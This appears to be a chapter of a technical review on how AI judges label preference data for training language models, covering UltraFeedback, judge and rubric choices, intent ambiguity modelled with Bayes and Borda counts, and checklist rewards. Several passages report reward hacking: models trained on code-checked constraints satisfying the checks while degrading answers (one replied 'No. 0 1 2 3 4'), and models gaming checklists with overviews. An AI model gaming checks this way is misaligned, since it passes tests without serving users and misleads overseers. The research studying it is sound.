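Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by giving 400 pairs of answers to three undergraduate and graduate students. A hundred pairs came from UltraFeedback and the rest from three sets of test questions. For each pair, a student could prefer either answer or declare a tie, so random choices would agree about 33 percent of the time.

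GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (54.7 to 58.1 percent, depending on the pair). When Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of the three students, agreement rose to 68.6 percent. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes and preferences, so GPT-4 seems to have matched the students' shared judgments better than those of any one student.

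The students had not written the prompts either, so their agreement, like that of the InstructGPT contractors, doesn't show that anyone understood what the requesters wanted. The test measures how closely GPT-4 and the students agree on which answers look like good responses to the prompt's text.

In Cui and colleagues' test, the students and GPT-4 often disagreed about ties and losses on coding, mathematics and logic questions, so an expert worked out the correct answers. The expert's results were close to the students' verdicts, which means GPT-4 had probably underrated the model that Cui and colleagues trained. Nobody can settle a disagreement about the vitamin D answers this way without asking the user.

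In another experiment, they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which the crowdworkers who made the requests had also picked the better replies. The model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is close to the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, although the samples differ. A version that also trained on three sets of human preferences, including Anthropic's, reached 71 percent.

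This is evidence in favour of AI judges. Requesters often prefer the plausible answer, and a judge trained on GPT-4's ratings can apparently predict a stranger's choice about as well as people can. But many of these paid crowdworkers probably had no unusual purpose that a judge could miss.

### Changing the judge

The labels depend on the judge as well as on the prompts and answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, kept UltraFeedback's prompts and answers but replaced GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a model built to compare two answers. They wanted one judge to label all the data in their experiments, including answers from the model they were training. The dataset contains no verdicts from requesters that the new labels could contradict.

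Their results also help explain why later pipelines often use answers from the model being trained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 length-corrected points on AlpacaEval 2.0 when it trained on its own answers and 3.1 when it trained on UltraFeedback's. But Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first benefits from varied answers and only later from high-quality ones.

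The way developers ask the judge for ratings also affects the trained model. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of asking a Llama model to rate answers from 0 to 9, using a modified UltraFeedback pipeline. The simplest, which had the judge score one answer at a time without detailed guidelines, produced the best trained model, with an average of 43.5 points across five benchmarks. The most elaborate, which had the judge compare two answers, follow guidelines written for the task and explain its ratings, produced a model that averaged 40.3. The average before any preference training was 34.0.

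This is somewhat at odds with the design of UltraFeedback. Cui et al. found a small advantage for rating aspects separately. Their reward model predicted human choices correctly 71.0 percent of the time with averaged aspect ratings and 69.9 percent with GPT-4's overall scores. But GPT-4 saw the four answers together only when it rated separate aspects, which could also explain the advantage. He et al. suspect that detailed checklists narrow what the judge takes into account.

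He and colleagues also used the judge's scores to select prompts. For each prompt, they collected five answers from different models and calculated the variance of the scores, which is large when some answers score well and others badly. Training on prompts with low variance worked best. Their explanation is that such prompts teach a model to make fine distinctions between answers of similar quality. This selection could disproportionately remove underspecified requests, which omit details that the best answer depends on. If the five models interpret such a request differently and the judge favours one interpretation, the scores will spread out and the prompt is more likely to be dropped. They did not test for this.

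### One model in every role

Yin and colleagues used a single model to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers. They told it to "guess a prompt" that a given persona might send, and later to rank its two answers by relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. The model gave no scores, so the data doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was.

Yin and colleagues then replaced some of the roles to see which mattered most. In each case, they trained Gemma-2-9B-it on about 10,000 prompts it had written itself and used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to score the result on AlpacaEval 2.0.

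| Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | no judge | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Llama-3-8B | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Gemma | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemma | GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the source of the answers. Gemma's verdicts contained useful information, since replacing them with random labels cut the win rate to 8.8 percent. Yin and colleagues conclude that Gemma is surprisingly good at judging its own answers.

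Length explains part of Gemma's advantage, and its lead over GPT-4o mini disappears when the win rates are corrected for length. When Yin and colleagues repeated the process with the improved model, the uncorrected win rate rose by 12 points, to 86.5 percent, while the corrected rate rose by only about 4, to 74.1 percent. No single written criterion had much influence. Removing any one from the judging instructions left the uncorrected win rate between 72.7 and 74.0 percent, so Gemma probably relied mainly on a general standard of quality it already had.

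In the published example of the result, Gemma was asked to name some famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. Before the training, it named ten and added a few words on each. Afterwards it named 33, sorted into groups. One of them, Emma Stone, was already a film star when she first appeared on Broadway. The longer list looks more complete, which was one of the judging criteria, but a person who asked for "some" names probably didn't need more than ten.

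This approach depends on a capable judge. When Yin and colleagues tried it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the win rate fell from 25.0 to 22.1 percent. They suspect that weaker models can't judge well enough to improve themselves.

### A recent pipeline with filters

Newer pipelines keep the same basic steps but select their pairs more carefully. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe an open family of language models from Japan, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They sampled most of the preference prompts at random from their instruction-tuning data, which mixes human-written and synthetic material. Of the smaller model's 154,561 preference pairs, 18,000 use prompts from a Magpie dataset and 3,000 use prompts from ichikara-instruction, which people wrote.

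For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen answer scored at least 7 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. A separate set of safety prompts had its own judging instructions and a scale from 1 to 5.

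The project builds training data only with models under open-source licences, so it could not use GPT-4, Claude or Llama as the judge. The judge it used, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers for the instruction-tuning stage and checked them, keeping only those it rated 5 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The new models therefore learned first to imitate gpt-oss-120b, and then from its judgments of their own answers.

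Liu and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b rewrite synthetic questions for an earlier stage of training so that each one "clearly expresses the user's intent", although no user had asked them. If important context was missing, gpt-oss-120b was to insert a short neutral description that made the task solvable. For a request such as "Make this email better", it would have to invent an email, and perhaps a reason for sending it. This rewriting gives the model being trained clear questions to learn from, but it removes examples in which that model has to notice that something is missing.

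To avoid rewarding length in the preference stage, Liu and colleagues discarded every pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, and told the judge to lower the score for repetition. Their length filter would have removed every pair of vitamin D answers with different ratings, because the higher-rated answer was always far longer. But the judge's criteria include depth and specificity, so between two answers of similar length, the judge can still give a higher rating to the one that covers more factors, whether or not the person asking needed them.

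## What the judge's score measures when there is no intent to check

To rate an answer's usefulness or depth, a judge needs some idea of what the answer is for, and an AI judge has to guess this from the prompt. A little algebra shows how the guess gets into the preference data and when it does harm.

### Labels with and without an intent

Let $g$ again be a requester's intent, and let $u(a,g)$ be the value of answer $a$ to someone with that intent, from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal. A person with intent $g$ writes a prompt $x$, reads two answers and picks the one with the higher value. By Bayes' rule, the share of people sending $x$ who have intent $g$ is

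$$p(g \mid x) = \frac{p(g)\,p(x \mid g)}{p(x)}$$

A label from the requester contains information about $g$ that the prompt lacks. Suppose someone types "Write a short bio for Alex" and prefers a text about Alex's career to one that mixes career and hobbies. The label suggests that they wanted a professional bio, which the prompt doesn't specify. Labels from many such people also show how common each intent is.

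A judge that sees only the prompt and the answers can't supply this information. Its choice depends only on those texts and chance, so among people who send $x$, the label is statistically independent of what each person wanted. The same is true of a contractor who judges answers to a customer's prompt, but the customer did have a $g$. When a model writes the prompt, the pipeline draws $x$ directly, without any $g$.

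The judge still needs some $g$ to work out $u(a,g)$. Let $q(g \mid x)$ be the weight it gives to each reading, where a reading is one specific hypothesis about what the prompt asks for. At best, the judge's score for an answer is the average value over these readings:

$$S_{\text{average}}(a) = \sum_g q(g \mid x)\,u(a,g)$$

A judge may instead settle on a single reading $\hat g$, usually the one with the most weight, and report the value under that reading alone:

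$$S_{\text{one}}(a) = u(a,\hat g)$$

Neither formula includes the real share $p(g \mid x)$. Both also assume the judge is right about $u$, which isn't true of a judge that overrates long answers.

### A short bio for Alex

The request for a bio can illustrate the difference, with invented numbers. Suppose it has two readings, a professional bio and a dating profile. Answer A is a professional bio. Answer B covers both Alex's work and private life. Response C asks what the bio is for. It is worth 0.8 under either reading because the person then gets a text that fits, but only after a delay.

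| | Value as a professional bio | Value as a dating profile | Average if 70% want the professional bio | Average if 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, professional bio | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| B, covers both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C, clarifying question | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A judge that gives the professional reading a weight of 0.7 and correctly averages over the readings ranks C first, then A, then B. A judge that settles on the professional reading gives A 1.0 and B 0.7. If it also scores C as a reply that contains no bio, it might give C only 0.1. A then becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one.

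Suppose that only 40 percent of the real users who send this prompt want a professional bio. A is then worth 0.52 on average across all of those who send it. Training on the pair teaches the model to replace a response worth 0.80 with A, and the dataset contains no evidence of the loss.

If a share $p$ of senders want the professional bio, A is worth $0.2 + 0.8p$ on average. It beats B only when $p$ is above 0.625 and beats C only when $p$ is above 0.75. The averaging judge gives the professional reading a weight of 0.7, so for the real senders it wrongly prefers A to B but correctly prefers C to A. The one-reading judge gets both pairs wrong. Either settling on the professional reading or scoring the question as if nobody would answer it would have been enough to put A ahead of C.

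Maximising the average is one sensible rule for an ambiguous request. A more cautious one is to compare the worst outcomes, which would also put C first, and would put A last.

### What training does with context it can't see

Labels from real requesters don't automatically produce these averages either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The requester's intent is hidden context, and so are the identity of the person judging, their momentary mistakes, and their judging instructions.

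Their main result concerns an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each answer. In this case, standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a,b)$$

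Here $n$ is the number of answers, $P(a,b)$ is the share of all comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, and an answer counts as tying with itself.

The proof, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out, is short. Training picks the rewards $r$ that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. At the minimum, changing the reward of any one answer slightly makes no difference to the loss, and this condition works out to

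$$\sum_b P(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's actual wins, and the right side is the wins the fitted rewards predict. Since the right side increases with $r(a)$, an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

In the bio example, people who want a professional bio prefer A to C and C to B. People who want a dating profile prefer C to B and B to A. If all of them judge correctly, each answer wins the following share of its comparisons with the other two. (Leaving out the tie with itself does not change the ranking.)

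| | Wins if 40% want the professional bio | Average value | Wins if 70% do | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.52 | 70% | 0.76 |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 15% | 0.70 |
| C | 80% | 0.80 | 65% | 0.80 |

When 70 percent want the professional bio, training favours A, although C has the higher average value. The majority gains only 0.2 from getting A instead of C, while the minority loses 0.6, but each comparison counts as one win however large the difference. When 40 percent want the professional bio, training ranks A above B, even though B is worth more on average and wins 60 percent of their direct comparisons. B falls behind because everyone prefers C to it. If the pipeline had never sampled C, B would have ranked above A.

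*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which the option with the highest total value loses because it isn't the best one for any single query. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, so poorer students miss information they need to pay for college, all to spare the majority a small inconvenience.

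The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. This is a reasonable assumption for careless mistakes, but it fails for the bio, where the intent strongly affects the value of A but not the value of B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is.

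The theorem holds for any source of hidden context, so it applies to AI judges too. With real requesters, $P(a,b)$ reflects how many people who send the prompt want each thing, but with an AI judge and a synthetic prompt, it reflects how often the judge settles on each reading. If the judge picks the professional reading 70 percent of the time, the wins are those in the 70 percent column, whatever real people want. Collecting more labels, or two comparisons at a time, gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge picks each reading.

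A judge that always uses its most likely reading produces even more one-sided labels. With two readings, the labels match those a majority vote would give if people were split according to the judge's weights, and the data contain no sign of the minority reading, which makes the problem harder to detect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, and used them to estimate how much of the variation in value the visible text explains. On Anthropic's data, the estimates from one version were 0.89 for pairs that raters had judged on helpfulness, 0.77 for pairs judged on harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, where the reward model's input doesn't show which standard applied.

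That method works because labels based on different standards contradict one another. It can reveal that standards may differ, but it can't reliably measure how much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no estimator that minimises an average loss can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people. If a single judge always picks the same reading, there may be no contradictions to find, so the data would look as if the prompts had only one meaning.

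### Is plausibility the only target left?

Even without a requester, an AI judge can measure more than plausibility (how much an answer looks to the judge like a good response to the prompt's text). In at least three kinds of cases, the missing intent does little or no harm.

#### Answers that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model learns by solving tasks it invents, without any outside data, so nobody asked for the solutions. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how this works for coding tasks. A programming environment checks that each task is valid and establishes the correct solution, and the model earns rewards for both good tasks and accurate solutions. In the formula, $u(a,g)$ is the same for every $g$, so the weights $q$ make no difference. A solution that looks convincing but is wrong gets no reward for accuracy, so for tasks like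 these the score measures something other than plausibility.

We have to measure how much of an answer's value the program checks, which is often very little for ordinary instructions. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check only length, format and keywords, and leaves every other constraint to a language model.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that models trained only to meet constraints checked by code can get worse at dealing with the request itself. Their training set had about 95,000 prompts, each an existing instruction with one to five such constraints added. Across five setups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of test constraints met rose from 27 to 45 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated how well the answers dealt with the request itself, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average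 rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

One of their examples comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model that they tested but did not train. It explained a topic well when the prompt contained only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check.

The proposed remedies also check whether an answer is plausible. Yoon and colleagues add a bonus for answers that the model, before this training, would have been likely to give to the request without its constraints. With this bonus, the models met 35 percent of the constraints and the quality rating stayed at 4.6. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a language model extract "the actual intent from the instruction" and reject answers that don't fulfil it. Both methods can catch a reply like the five numbers, which is useless under any reading. But an intent that a model extracts can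 come only from the prompt and the model's assumptions. For Alex's bio, the model would have to pick a reading or leave the question open.

#### Requests on which all readings agree

A judge can pick the better answer without information about the intent if that answer is better for every possible intent. If $u(a,g) > u(b,g)$ for every intent $g$ that a sender might have, then $a$ has the higher average for any weights, and a judge that assumes just one of these intents also scores $a$ higher. For example, a bio that gets Alex's name wrong is worse than an otherwise identical one that gets it right, whether it is for an employer or a date. Olmo's developers paired answers from a large model with answers from a very small one, and in many of these pairs one answer was probably better for every intent.

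When a judge prefers the same response under both readings, wrong weights on the readings can't change the label, but the label can still be wrong if the judge's values are wrong. For example, C is better than B under both readings, but a judge that gives an unanswered question 0.1 will prefer B under both.

A trained reward model can also misrank two answers when everyone agrees which is better. In the idealised case above, the answer everyone prefers always gets the higher reward. But a real reward model has to score all answers with the same parameters, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a proof that a simple model of this type can make this mistake. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

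To find out how many pairs are safe in this sense, researchers would have to give each pair to people with different purposes and see whether they choose the same answer. The share of safe pairs is likely to be lower when the two answers are close in quality, because a small difference in purpose can then change which one is better. He and colleagues found that training worked best on prompts whose answers had similar scores, so a pipeline that selects such prompts may end up with more pairs whose correct label depends on intent.

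Agreement between AI judges can't replace this test, because the judges can agree by all making the same assumption about the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out models, human and AI judges agreed on about 90 percent of comparisons for ordinary prompts. For prompts adapted to a particular user, they agreed on about 50 percent, and human judges agreed with one another on only 40 percent. The sample was small and the figures varied widely. When judging separate aspects of the answers to the adapted prompts, AI judges agreed with each other about 92 percent of the time and with people about 59 percent.

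#### A judge that knows what people usually want

Suppose the judge's weights match the real shares, so that $q(g \mid x) = p(g \mid x)$ for every prompt, and the judge averages properly. Its highest-scoring answer is then the one worth most, on average, to the people who send that prompt. An assistant that sees only the prompt can't do better than giving that answer, because it doesn't know the sender's intent either. Such scores could even be better training data than real requesters' choices, because they include how much better one answer is than another and so avoid the problem with the Borda count.

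The weights don't have to be exact. When 40 percent of senders want a professional bio, a judge will rank A and B correctly with any weight below 0.625 on that reading. But good weights help little if the judge then ignores the less likely readings. Even with the correct weight of 0.4, such a judge would treat the request as one for a dating profile. It would correctly rank B above A, but if it scored C as an unanswered question, it would still reject the best response.

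The best evidence that a model can predict what people want comes from web search. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing collected judgments from the people who had made the searches, at or near the time they needed the results. These judgments yielded about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. GPT-4 was 28 percent more accurate than typical crowd workers at matching the searchers' judgments, while the best crowd workers were 19 percent more accurate and Microsoft's own employees 24 percent. An AI judge can therefore predict the preferences of absent requesters more accurately than human stand-ins do.

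In a separate test on a public collection of searches, Thomas and colleagues varied what they told GPT-4 and measured how well it agreed with the people who had devised the searches. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 when GPT-4 had only the query, the document and an instruction to rate topic and trustworthiness separately. It rose only to 0.64 when they added the searcher's written description of what they wanted. For these searches, the few words of the query apparently made most of the intent clear.

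It also helped that GPT-4 had instructions to assume the searcher was writing a report on the topic. The people who devised the searches had worked under much the same instructions, so they and GPT-4 assumed the same purpose. There is no similar convention about why someone would request a bio.

These results also depended on real searchers, whose judgments Microsoft used to choose the model and the wording of its instructions. When Thomas and colleagues paraphrased their best instructions in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they saw no obvious reason why some versions did better. Without the searchers' judgments, they could not have known which version to use.

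Thomas and colleagues also explain why more labels don't correct a wrong assumption. Some people type a query only to reach a particular website. Labellers who don't realise this give that website no credit, and hiring more labellers with the same misunderstanding repeats the error. A judge with the wrong weights for Alex's bio would likewise repeat its error on every similar prompt.

A developer who relies on this argument needs to decide what a label is meant to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designers' own judgment, labels that serve as evidence, and labels that have authority because the people who gave them represent the public. Coyne argues that when an AI judge applies written principles, the principles extend the designers' judgment, while the judge's sense of how they apply can be evidence drawn from its training text.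 On a synthetic prompt, that could be evidence of what people generally mean by such words. Coyne adds that agreement between raters is a poor check on evidence about a population's preferences, because a divided population should produce disagreement.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. To test whether this replacement is sound for a synthetic prompt, researchers would have to find people who send the same prompt for their own reasons, record what each wants before they see any answers, and compare their choices with the judge's. Outside raters could not replace these people, because they may perceive a conversation differently from those who took part in it. *Online vs Offline* (2024), which compares users' and outsiders' ratings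 of social chatbots, cites earlier work by Komatani and colleagues that found this difference between participants and outside annotators.

Researchers could run such a test for "Write a short bio for Alex", since many people send something like it, but not for the request for a report on the legal risks of TurpCo Industries, the company from Yin and colleagues' persona. If nobody ever sends a prompt, $p(x)$ is zero and the share of senders with each intent is undefined. Researchers could test the judge on similar requests from real company lawyers, but they would have to decide which requests count as similar, and the lawyers would have reasons for asking that the synthetic prompt may lack.

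## Literal and charitable readings in judging rubrics

When there is no requester to consult, the wording of an AI judge's rubric (the written criteria it must apply) largely determines what counts as following an instruction. A literal reading requires an answer only to meet the words and constraints in the prompt, while a charitable reading requires it to serve the purpose those words most likely had. Most answers fare the same under both. When an answer meets every stated constraint but is of little use, or is useful but breaks a constraint, the choice of rubric can decide which answer the judge prefers.

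### Two standards in one dataset

Cui and colleagues used both literal and charitable readings in UltraFeedback. For the instruction-following rating, they had GPT-4 "Evaluate alignment between output and intent". Their template divides an instruction into a task goal, described as the "intended outcome", and restrictions such as a style, a format or a required method. An answer that meets every requirement gets a 5, and one with minor deviations gets a 4. An answer gets a 3 if it achieves the goal but neglects the restrictions, if it does the reverse, or if it attends to both with slight deviations.

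Most of the prompts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, unlike those from ShareGPT users, were written without anyone intending an outcome. For those prompts, GPT-4 either made up an intent or judged by the text alone.

For the written critiques, GPT-4 was instructed to act as a teacher whose suggestions would not add "new requirements that are not mentioned in the instructions", which is close to a literal reading. GPT-4 was using the aspect-rating template when it marked down the short vitamin D answers for omitting factors the user had not asked about. That complaint would have broken the rule for critiques. Cui and colleagues took the preference pairs for their main reward model from the aspect ratings, so that model learned from the more charitable standard.

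### Overall verdicts

Under many rubrics, the judge reads the prompt and the answers, weighs whatever the rubric lists, and returns a single score or winner. The judge has to supply any requirement the requester left unstated, guided by a few general criteria.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) studied how machine-made labels can supplement human ones. They asked Gemini 3 Flash which response in each of 155,577 pairs from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) "better satisfies the user's intent". The criteria were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and, where applicable, creativity. They did not include compliance with stated constraints.

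Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so each vote is evidence of the user's intent. Driss and colleagues left out ties and found that Gemini picked the same answer as the visitor 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They tried only one wording of Gemini's instructions, so we can't tell whether asking about intent helped.

Some of the listed criteria are guesses about what users want. Visitors chose the shorter response in 40 percent of the pairs, so a judge that always rewards depth and detail would often disagree with them.

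Driss and colleagues used human choices to decide how much to trust Gemini's. They trained a reward model on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 Gemini labels. When every label counted equally, the model's loss on held-out prompts from experts hardly fell. The loss fell after an algorithm learned to weight some examples more than others, using 3,000 separate human comparisons as its target. Developers using purely synthetic prompts have no votes from the requesters to use as such a target.

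The judge prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for LLM-jp-4 mentions neither intent nor stated constraints. Its criteria, such as usefulness and depth, apply to any request. A missed word limit lowers the score only if the judge thinks it makes the answer less useful or relevant, and even then the answer's strengths can make up for it. Under their safety prompt, a single violation should bring the score down to 1 or 2, even if the rest of the answer is safe and useful.

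*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can predict the grade a judge will give them, used a compromise between literal and charitable readings. Llama 3.3 70B graded answers as "great", "ok" or "bad" on six criteria, including instruction-following. On that criterion, a "great" answer follows every instruction perfectly, an "ok" answer may have "minor deviations that don't impact quality", and a "bad" answer ignores "important constraints". The overall grade is "great" only if all six grades are "great", and it is "bad" if any of them is "bad".

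To apply this rubric, a judge has to know which constraints are important and what counts as quality, and both depend on what the answer is for. The grades also vary with the judge. Ashley and colleagues found that grades became harsher when they replaced Llama with GPT OSS 120B and kept the rubric, though the new judge also tended to give many answers the same grade.

### Constraints that a program can check

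IFEval, the benchmark of precise instructions, takes the literal reading as far as it will go. Its prompts contain constraints that software can verify, such as a word count or a required keyword. Let $c_i(a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ meets constraint number $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt with $k$ constraints, the benchmark can count each one separately or give credit only when the answer meets them all:

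$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i(a)$$

Both versions have a strict and a loose form. The loose form cleans up the answer slightly before checking it, which is a small step towards a charitable reading.

Even counting words requires interpretation. A program that splits text at spaces counts "dishwasher-safe" as one word, while a program that also splits at hyphens counts it as two. The programmer has to choose one of these rules, though a person who asks for 50 words has probably never thought about the difference.

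InFoBench extends the approach to more open-ended requirements and measures the share that an answer meets. The strictest score in FollowBench counts only answers that meet every constraint. All of these benchmarks score answers only against requirements that somebody wrote in advance.

That is tolerable in a test, but developers also use such checks as training rewards, where nobody supplies the unstated requirements. This probably explains why Yoon and colleagues and the Olmo developers both saw answers get worse in other respects when they trained models on such constraints alone.

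Conversely, training a model on general quality can make it worse at following explicit constraints. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs chosen by Skywork, a highly ranked reward model, strongly improved its AlpacaEval results but lowered its IFEval score from 72.5 to 68.0 percent. That score is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint under strict checking. The literal and charitable standards evidently reward partly different skills, so training on one can weaken performance on the other.

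### Checklists and rubrics for a single prompt

The same paper's main proposal is reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, a method meant to cover both stated and unstated requirements. A model writes a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each prompt. The 130,000 prompts came from real users in WildChat, but none of those users helped write or check the lists.

The researchers compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct way, a model extracts the requirements from the prompt, and the resulting checklist tends to repeat the prompt in smaller pieces. The other way starts with answers of varying quality from four Qwen models, which range from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then uses these answers to list all the ways an answer to the prompt could fail, and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100.

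Starting from failures can reveal requirements that people leave unstated because they take them for granted. It can also miss requirements if all four models read an ambiguous prompt the same way, because their answers then won't show that another reading exists. When the researchers graded checklists for 50 instructions by hand, they found those based on sample answers more comprehensive than the direct ones, at 82 percent against 74 percent. GPT-4o graded checklists for all 500 instructions in the test set and found the opposite, at 65 percent against 69 percent. The two sets of instructions differ, and the graders may also have different ideas of what a complete checklist contains.

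To turn a checklist into preference data, the model in training writes two answers to each prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each item, 25 times over, and the program takes the average. If code can verify an item exactly, the program also runs that code, which returns 0 or 100, and averages the result with the judge's score. The total for an answer is

$$r(x,a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(a)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

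where $s_i(a)$ is the score of answer $a$ on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the importance of that item. The higher total decides the chosen answer. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item and trained on them with DPO.

An answer is acceptable by their own definition only if it satisfies every item. The weighted average is more lenient, because an answer can fail an item and still win.

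In early experiments, the models learned to satisfy the checklists by giving a general overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a requirement, with the maximum importance of 100, that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a tone that suits the context. The requirements that no user stated thus come partly from the model that reads the prompt and writes the checklist, and partly from researchers who had seen training go wrong.

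All the trained models in the table below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned from WildChat prompts. Only the source of the labels differed.

| Source of the labels | IFEval, average | InFoBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| AI judge rating UltraFeedback's four aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
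| same judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study. The share of FollowBench answers that met every constraint rose by 4 points, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general quality, rose by 3 points. The same judge with nearly the same prompt but no checklist made the model worse on both benchmarks in the table, so the checklists account for the difference. But the gain on IFEval was small, and under strict checking of whole prompts the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6. Skywork's labels improved the model much more on AlpacaEval than checklists did.

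A developer doesn't have to turn such scores into pairs. The total $r(x,a)$ can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which preserves how much better one answer was than another. Rubrics used this way are usually called instance-specific rubrics, meaning sets of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Whoever writes the criteria supplies the unstated requirements. A doctor writing a rubric for a medical question can add the warning that patients tend to forget to ask about, and a model can add what its training suggests such questions need. If the prompt is synthetic, neither can ask what the answer was for, because no real person made the request.

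### Polished answers that miss the instruction

A charitable rubric depends on the judge being able to tell a useful answer from an impressive one. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of this ability, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It contains 419 pairs of answers, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't but is often better written.

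To make the largest group of difficult pairs, the researchers looked for two instructions that were similar but clearly different. They had a weak model answer the first, took the reference answer to the second, which usually came from a stronger model, and presented both answers as responses to the first instruction. They discarded pairs that most of their ChatGPT-based judges got right and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed on the better answer 94 percent of the time, compared with 66 and 63 percent in two earlier datasets.

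When asked only to pick the better output, GPT-4 was right on 93.5 percent of the ordinary pairs and 73.1 percent of the difficult ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the difficult pairs. ChatGPT's low score is partly due to the researchers having selected the pairs that it got wrong.

Zeng and colleagues then added a few written rules, including one to prioritize whether the output "honestly executes the instruction". GPT-4's accuracy on the difficult pairs rose to 80.8 percent. A few lines in a rubric can therefore make a judge much less likely to reward polish. With the same rules, accuracy was only 76.6 percent when GPT-4 reasoned briefly before its verdict.

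They also had GPT-4 write its own criteria for each instruction, much as the checklist method does. Together with the rules, these criteria gave 82.0 percent accuracy. The gain came from pairs in which one answer responded to a different instruction. On the 47 pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately unhelpful or incorrect answer to the right instruction, accuracy fell from 77.7 to 73.4 percent, a difference of about two pairs that may be chance.

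*ReIFE* (2024) studies the question on a larger scale, with 38 models as judges and four datasets of human verdicts, because LLMBar had compared prompting methods on only five models. Current judges are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023 and would probably score higher on LLMBar. But the checklist experiments suggest that the rubric still matters with later models, since the quality of one judge's training data depended on whether it had a checklist.

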